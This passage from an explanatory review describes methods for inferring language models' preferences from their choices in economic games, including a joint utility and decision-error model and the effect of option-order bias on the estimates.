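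MacDermott and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. The objection is weaker when researchers compare two specific goals. If the coin moves, an agent trying to reach it should behave differently from one trying to go right. Researchers can check for that difference without agreeing on what a goal is, though they still need to have thought of both possibilities.

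### Inferring language models' preferences from their choices

Researchers often study language models' preferences by requiring a model to pick one option from a list, then working out which utilities would explain its picks. For example, Cook and colleagues (2026) estimated how much models dislike inequality from how the models divided money. Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated attitudes to risk from the probabilities with which models chose each option.

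These tasks usually isolate one preference at a time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) instead uses games in which several preferences can conflict. In each round, the model and a scripted partner both receive 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10. In one game, the number is a contribution that earns money for both players but costs the contributor more than they get back. In another, players contribute to avoid a shared loss. In the third, the number is the effort they put into taking from a shared resource that can run out. The choices also affect an environmental score, which does not count towards either player's earnings.

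A single contribution can fit several goals. Suppose each token contributed costs the model 0.5 and gives its partner 0.75, and the game lasts one round. A player that cares about only one thing should act as follows:

| What the player cares about | Partner much poorer, contributing helps the environment | Partner much poorer, contributing harms the environment | Partner much richer, contributing helps the environment |
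|---|---|---|---|
| Its own money | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Its partner's money | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |
| The environment | Contributes | Keeps | Contributes |
| Equal earnings | Contributes | Contributes | Keeps |

In the first situation, a contribution rules out pure selfishness but fits the other three goals equally well. Choices in the other two situations distinguish among those three goals. Abels and colleagues varied the players' starting wealth and the environmental effect of contributing, along with other features, across 500 scenarios for each game.

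In longer games, a selfish player may contribute in order to get something back. If the partner copies the model's previous contribution, each token the model contributes costs it 0.5 now and earns it 0.75 in the next round. A selfish player that plans ahead will therefore contribute in every round except the last, while one that thinks only about the current round will never contribute. This means that only a contribution in the last round distinguishes generosity from far-sighted selfishness. Abels and colleagues told the models exactly how the partner would behave, which reduced the need to guess what the models believed.

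### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

Abels and colleagues estimate what a model values and how it makes decisions at the same time. Let $X$ be its own earnings, $Y$ its partner's earnings and $E$ the environmental score. Apart from a constant scale, its utility is

$$U = \theta_m\,[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env}\,E$$

The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ represent how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment. $\theta_a$ is the share of its concern for money that goes to its partner. A negative $\theta_{eq}$ means it likes inequality.

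The choice rule is a softmax with several additions. A model may discount future rewards, plan only one step ahead on some decisions, tend to repeat its last action, or occasionally choose at random. Without these additions, the observer could mistake short-sightedness for selfishness. The random choices also limit how much the observer can learn from any one decision. If a model chooses at random 5 per cent of the time, each of the 11 possible numbers has a probability of at least 0.0045. One choice can then favour one set of preferences over another by at most about 210 to 1.

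Some of the method's assumptions cannot come from the data. The sizes of the three weights must add up to 1, because the predicted choices would be the same whether all the weights were doubled or the consistency parameter was. That parameter also cannot be negative, which rules out a model whose goal is the opposite of what it seems to be and that always chooses the worst option for achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the guest who hates tea shows why an assumption like this is necessary.

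Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave the models instructions describing 24 sets of priorities, and added a condition with no such instructions. For each game, a model with a given set of priorities played 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once, making 1,400 plays. The repetitions help show how much of the model's behaviour is random.

Estimating the models' preferences and decision errors together predicted their new choices better than assuming that they planned perfectly. The inferred preferences broadly matched the priorities in the instructions, although the exact weights varied between models and games. The experimenters knew what each model was supposed to value, so this comparison is a useful check. The result does not show what the models value without instructions, and all three models are much smaller than the leading ones.

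### When the order of the options matters

Abels and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which language models' choices changed with the order of the options or the way researchers presented the task. These effects are a particular problem when a model has no preference between the options, because a habit of picking the first one can then determine the result.

Suppose the softmax rule, with a consistency parameter of 1, describes a model's choices, but being first on the list adds 1 to an option's utility.

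| How much more the model values A than B | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when B is first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |

A researcher who always listed A first would see the indifferent model choose A 73 per cent of the time and conclude that the model preferred it. Repeating the question in the same order would make this conclusion look more certain. Showing the options in both orders solves the problem here, because the indifferent model then chooses A half the time on average, while the model that prefers A chooses it 69 per cent of the time.

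If a model always picks whichever option is listed first, reversing the order reveals a strong habit but does not show that the model is indifferent between the options. It may have a preference too weak to overcome the habit. The researcher could test for this by gradually improving the second option and seeing when the model switches.

### Whether the choices reflect a stable goal

If small changes in wording or order alter a model's choices, the model may have no lasting preferences. An estimation method will still produce a set of weights, because it looks for the ones that fit best. Abels and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. Besides the games, they gave the models 15 sets of choice tasks meant to measure the same preferences, ten established and five of their own design. The preferences they inferred from these tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in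 the games.

On the other hand, a model fitted to behaviour in one game did help predict behaviour in the others. A simple habit, such as always picking high numbers, would not easily explain this, because a high number is a generous contribution in the first two games but takes more from the shared resource in the third. A player that consistently cares about its partner should therefore tend to choose high numbers in the first two games and low numbers in the third.

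Abels and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found models' economic choices were substantially consistent but affected by context. Both findings can be true if a model has fairly stable priorities but the wording of a task affects how it applies them. The games are similar in many ways, though, including their scripted partners and how they present the results. Successfully predicting a model's choices in one game from its choices in another is decent evidence that its priorities extend beyond a single game, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a real budget or fishery.
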